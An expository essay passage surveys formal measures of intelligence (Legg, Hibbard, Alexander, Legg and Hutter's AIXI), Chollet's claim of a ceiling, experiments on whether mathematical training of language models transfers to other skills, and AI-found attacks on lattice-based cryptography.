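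Legg also proved a limit on proofs that a predictor is good. For any sound formal system, there is a number m such that, when n is greater than m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a program could search the system's proofs and output such a predictor. The program would need only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. But the predictor must have a complexity of about n bits, and when n is large, a program that short cannot output it.

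Legg estimated that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, so the limit applies even to sequences that very short programs generate. New axioms raise m by at most about the number of bits they contain, as with Chaitin's limit on Ω. Legg concluded that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, as AI companies already do.

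### Levels without a top

In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard turned a similar game into a measure of intelligence. In each round, an agent and an opponent both choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins if the choices match. Hibbard grouped the opponents into levels, with more computing time for those at higher levels. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to beat every opponent. An agent that needs no more computing time than the opponents at some level cannot advance much further, because an opponent can simulate it and choose the opposite. But for each level, an agent that uses more time can simulate all the opponents there, so intelligence on this measure has no upper limit.

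Hibbard's levels are whole numbers. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, uses ordinals instead. He imagines an agent in an empty room with nothing to do but list everything it knows, forever. It knows, among other things, that certain programs describe ordinals. A program that prints only descriptions of ordinals describes the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. So a program that prints nothing describes 0, a program that prints that program describes 1, and a program that prints descriptions of 0, 1, 2 and so on forever describes ω.

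The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those it recognises in this way. No program can print a description of every such ordinal, because the program itself would then describe an ordinal larger than any it prints. Every agent therefore has a level of intelligence, and there is always a higher level.

Going from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 is routine, but reaching ω·2 requires noticing the pattern, and reaching ω² requires noticing a pattern among such patterns. Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the one before. However, he describes an agent that knows about a very large ordinal only because it trusts what its mathematics professor said. That agent would score as high as one that had worked it out, so the measure doesn't distinguish between being told the right facts and being able to find them.

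Alexander proved that if agent A knows B's program, and knows that everything B lists is true, then A has a higher level than B. A can write a program that prints every description B recognises, and that program describes an ordinal beyond all of B's. He argues that a machine would normally know both these things about any machine it designs, so the new machine would have a lower level than its designer. This would be a problem for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines.

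The argument doesn't fit how people build AI systems. Developers train a model and then test it, without knowing that everything it states is true. The measure also ignores speed, because it allows every agent unlimited time to list what it knows. A machine could therefore design another that has a lower level but proves theorems a million times faster.

### A measure with a maximum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness, and the total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is

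Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum covers all environments. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has about a millionth.

The weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by always choosing the action with the greatest expected reward, given everything it has observed. AIXI isn't computable, and no computable agent equals its score.

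Computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as we like, though. AIXI gets all but a tiny part of its expected reward within some finite number of steps, and a program could store the best actions for those steps in an enormous table. A better computable agent is therefore always possible, but the remaining gain shrinks towards zero. An agent with 99% of AIXI's score can improve by only about 1%, however much more it learns to do.

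The ceiling in Legg and Hutter's measure comes from its weights. Hibbard objected that they give more weight to easy environments than to difficult ones. His own measure has no ceiling because each new level counts as much as the one before. Legg and Hutter's weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

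Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. A program that only proved theorems would probably also score low. It could keep proving harder theorems forever and raise its score only slightly.

### A ball that gets rounder

The AI researcher François Chollet also thinks intelligence has a ceiling. In posts from March 2026, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he criticises the idea that intelligence is like height and can always increase. He describes it as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and says this ratio has an optimal limit. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks smart people have not quite reached the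 limit.

A guessing game illustrates such a limit. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 1,000,000, and we try to find it with yes-or-no questions. If each question halves the range, 20 questions are always enough. No strategy can guarantee success with 19, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 numbers. So no machine can guarantee finding the number in fewer questions than a child who has learned to halve the range.

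Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that some errors are unavoidable because chance affects the outcome. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and each toss is independent, nobody can expect to predict it correctly more than 70% of the time. For most tasks, nobody has measured how close people come to such limits.

Chollet could accept all the theorems of Legg, Hibbard and Alexander and still deny that they show intelligence has no ceiling. The disagreement is over whether a reasoner that does more with the same information, given more time or memory, is more intelligent. In the guessing game, the answers contain too little information for extra thought to help. In mathematics, the axioms of ZFC fit on a page and are enough to derive every theorem of the system, so a reasoner needs more thought, not more data, to prove more of them. Chollet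 treats processing speed, working memory and perfect recall as advantages separate from intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from external tools. By his definition, mathematics could have unlimited room for more capable reasoners while intelligence has a ceiling.

But an ability that has a ceiling can still be worth improving near that ceiling. In the search model of Barkeshli and colleagues, the effective number of choices per step, b, cannot fall below 1, the value for a reasoner that never takes a wrong step. Judgement therefore has an optimal limit, as Chollet describes. With time for 10¹² attempts, lowering b slightly, from 1.01 to 1.001, makes the longest proof within reach about ten times as long, increasing it from nearly 2,800 steps to about 27,600.

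Smith argues that AI could change the world even if Chollet is right about intelligence. Companies can run more copies of a model by building more data centres, but it is hard to increase the number of people. A computer can also search far more data than people can communicate to one another, looking for patterns that may be too complicated to write in a textbook.

### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

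If mathematical ability is part of a general intelligence, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at other things. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that are strong at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. Because these models differ in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

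They trained copies of the model on mathematics problems only. Some copies learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives the percentage scores of the original model, the imitating copy that did better at mathematics, and the copy trained by reinforcement.

| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement |
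|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

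Imitation improved the model's mathematics but badly damaged some of its other skills. Reinforcement learning improved scores on every test outside mathematics, although the gain in following instructions was tiny. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal workings much less than imitation did, which may be why the model forgot less.

The jump in planning makes up about two-thirds of the improvement on the four tests of science, programming, planning and healthcare. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same original model under their own settings, and it scored 54.3 on planning instead of 10.7. Much of the earlier gain could therefore come from learning to give answers in a form the test accepts rather than from better planning.

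Cheng and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement training on mathematics problems from Huan's collection, using Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
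| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Training on the same problems made Qwen better at science and planning but worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Cheng and colleagues attribute these effects to changes in which of its existing strategies a model prefers. In their account, a model improves on another task if the strategies it comes to prefer also work there, and gets worse if they crowd out the ones that task needs.

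In one test, Qwen answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question.

Results are similarly mixed when models get many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, training raised Qwen's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 16% to 33%. But when each model had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, the original model solved 27 and the trained model solved 25. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

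Other experiments give conflicting results on how far mathematical training transfers to other subjects. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models trained on either mathematics or programming failed at the other. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics kept or slightly raised small models' scores in programming and general reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

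Skills seem to carry over more easily from other subjects to mathematics than from mathematics to other subjects. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model solved 36% of hard olympiad problems within 32 attempts after extra training on logic puzzles alone, up from 16%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four subjects improved a small Qwen model's mathematics, while training in other subjects hardly affected its skill at logic and puzzles. One possible reason is that these models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning helps them use it.

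All these models, like the one in SGS, are probably too small to be good evidence about the strongest systems. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra are good at both mathematics and programming, but their makers trained them on both. After the October release, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell whether it would work outside mathematics. He thought it could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a subject where a machine can check the answers.

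### What a proof cannot decide

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* (2026), the mathematician and epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues that even complete success in mathematics would still leave out much of intelligence. He is responding to startups that hope to master intelligence by mastering mathematical reasoning, and he compares this hope with Enlightenment attempts to base law and politics on mathematics.

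One of his examples is the Prussian legal code of 1794. Its drafters wrote more than 17,000 articles to build a logical structure that covered every possible situation. But they left technical terms undefined, so readers often had to consult older Roman law to understand them. The code still did not cover many situations, and judges could not rely on earlier decisions, so they had to use their own interpretation.

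Another example is the French courts' practice of adding up fractions of proofs, which Voltaire mocked. Eight pieces of hearsay could count as a full proof, even if they all repeated the same groundless rumour. This is a weaker example, because the mistake is partly mathematical. A better mathematician would not have added up the eight pieces, because they were not independent evidence.

Kucharski's argument is stronger when it concerns goals. The American Declaration of Independence called human equality self-evident. In 1863 Abraham Lincoln called it a proposition, knowing that many people denied it when it came to slavery. No calculation could have settled that dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what to value. Kucharski concludes that mathematics can help us reach our goals faster but cannot determine what those goals should be.

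Legg and Hutter similarly separate ability from goals, since the environment determines the rewards and they measure an agent's intelligence by how well it gets them. So Kucharski gives a good reason to expect that a perfect theorem prover could still be a poor judge or politician, but he doesn't show that there is a ceiling on how good a judge or politician can be.

### Codes that better mathematics can break

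In most practical matters, people need more than mathematics. Cryptography is the clearest exception, because the security of a code usually depends on the assumption that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. Anyone who finds a fast method can attack the code without new measurements or agreement about goals.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to effectively halve the strength of its keys, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. For a key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, half the strength would mean 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

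Anthropic's results of 30 November are about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds. Cryptographers use this difficulty to protect messages from future quantum computers. Two current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use module lattices, whose repeating structure allows shorter keys.

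In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a quantum attack on this structure. When the number of repeating parts is fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each part. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth, as with 2ⁿ. When n doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while n to the power log n (with logarithms to base 2) grows only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Making the parts larger therefore gives much less protection than designers had thought.

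The attack does not break the standards, which keep n at 256 and become more secure by using more parts. The simple formula also leaves out factors that are enormous in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach.

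The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether improvements will threaten the standards. It still recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant codes, because a much less powerful quantum computer could break the older ones. It also advises people to choose the highest security level they can, combine codes that depend on different mathematics, and standardise more alternatives. According to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move.

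Better mathematics also helped the defenders. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind codes that use lattices without the repeating structure. Anthropic also found no faster attack on the main codes of that kind, and none for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code. The panel counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured codes are secure. A failed search is better evidence when the searcher is more capable, so stronger AI systems could give people more confidence in the codes those systems fail to break.

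In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson calls the attack a huge development in cryptanalysis but sees no imminent danger, because it needs a quantum computer and enormous resources, and people use the codes it targets only with another layer of protection. In 2022 he had asked colleagues why they did not choose a less structured problem and accept longer keys, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. He now expects the field to fall back on codes based on less structured problems.

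In October, by contrast, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results in OpenAI's release. Many of those results matter far more to mathematicians than an attack on one signature scheme, but the attack ended HAWK's candidacy within a day. The practical power of a mathematical result depends largely on whether somebody has already built something that relies on the answer.

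Even in cryptography, there are codes that no reasoner can break. With a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of a message by a random amount. Only the sender and the receiver know the shifts, and they never use them again. An intercepted three-letter message could stand for YES, NOT or any other three letters, depending on the shifts. An eavesdropper, however good at mathematics, learns nothing about which it is, because every three-letter message fits the intercepted letters equally well.
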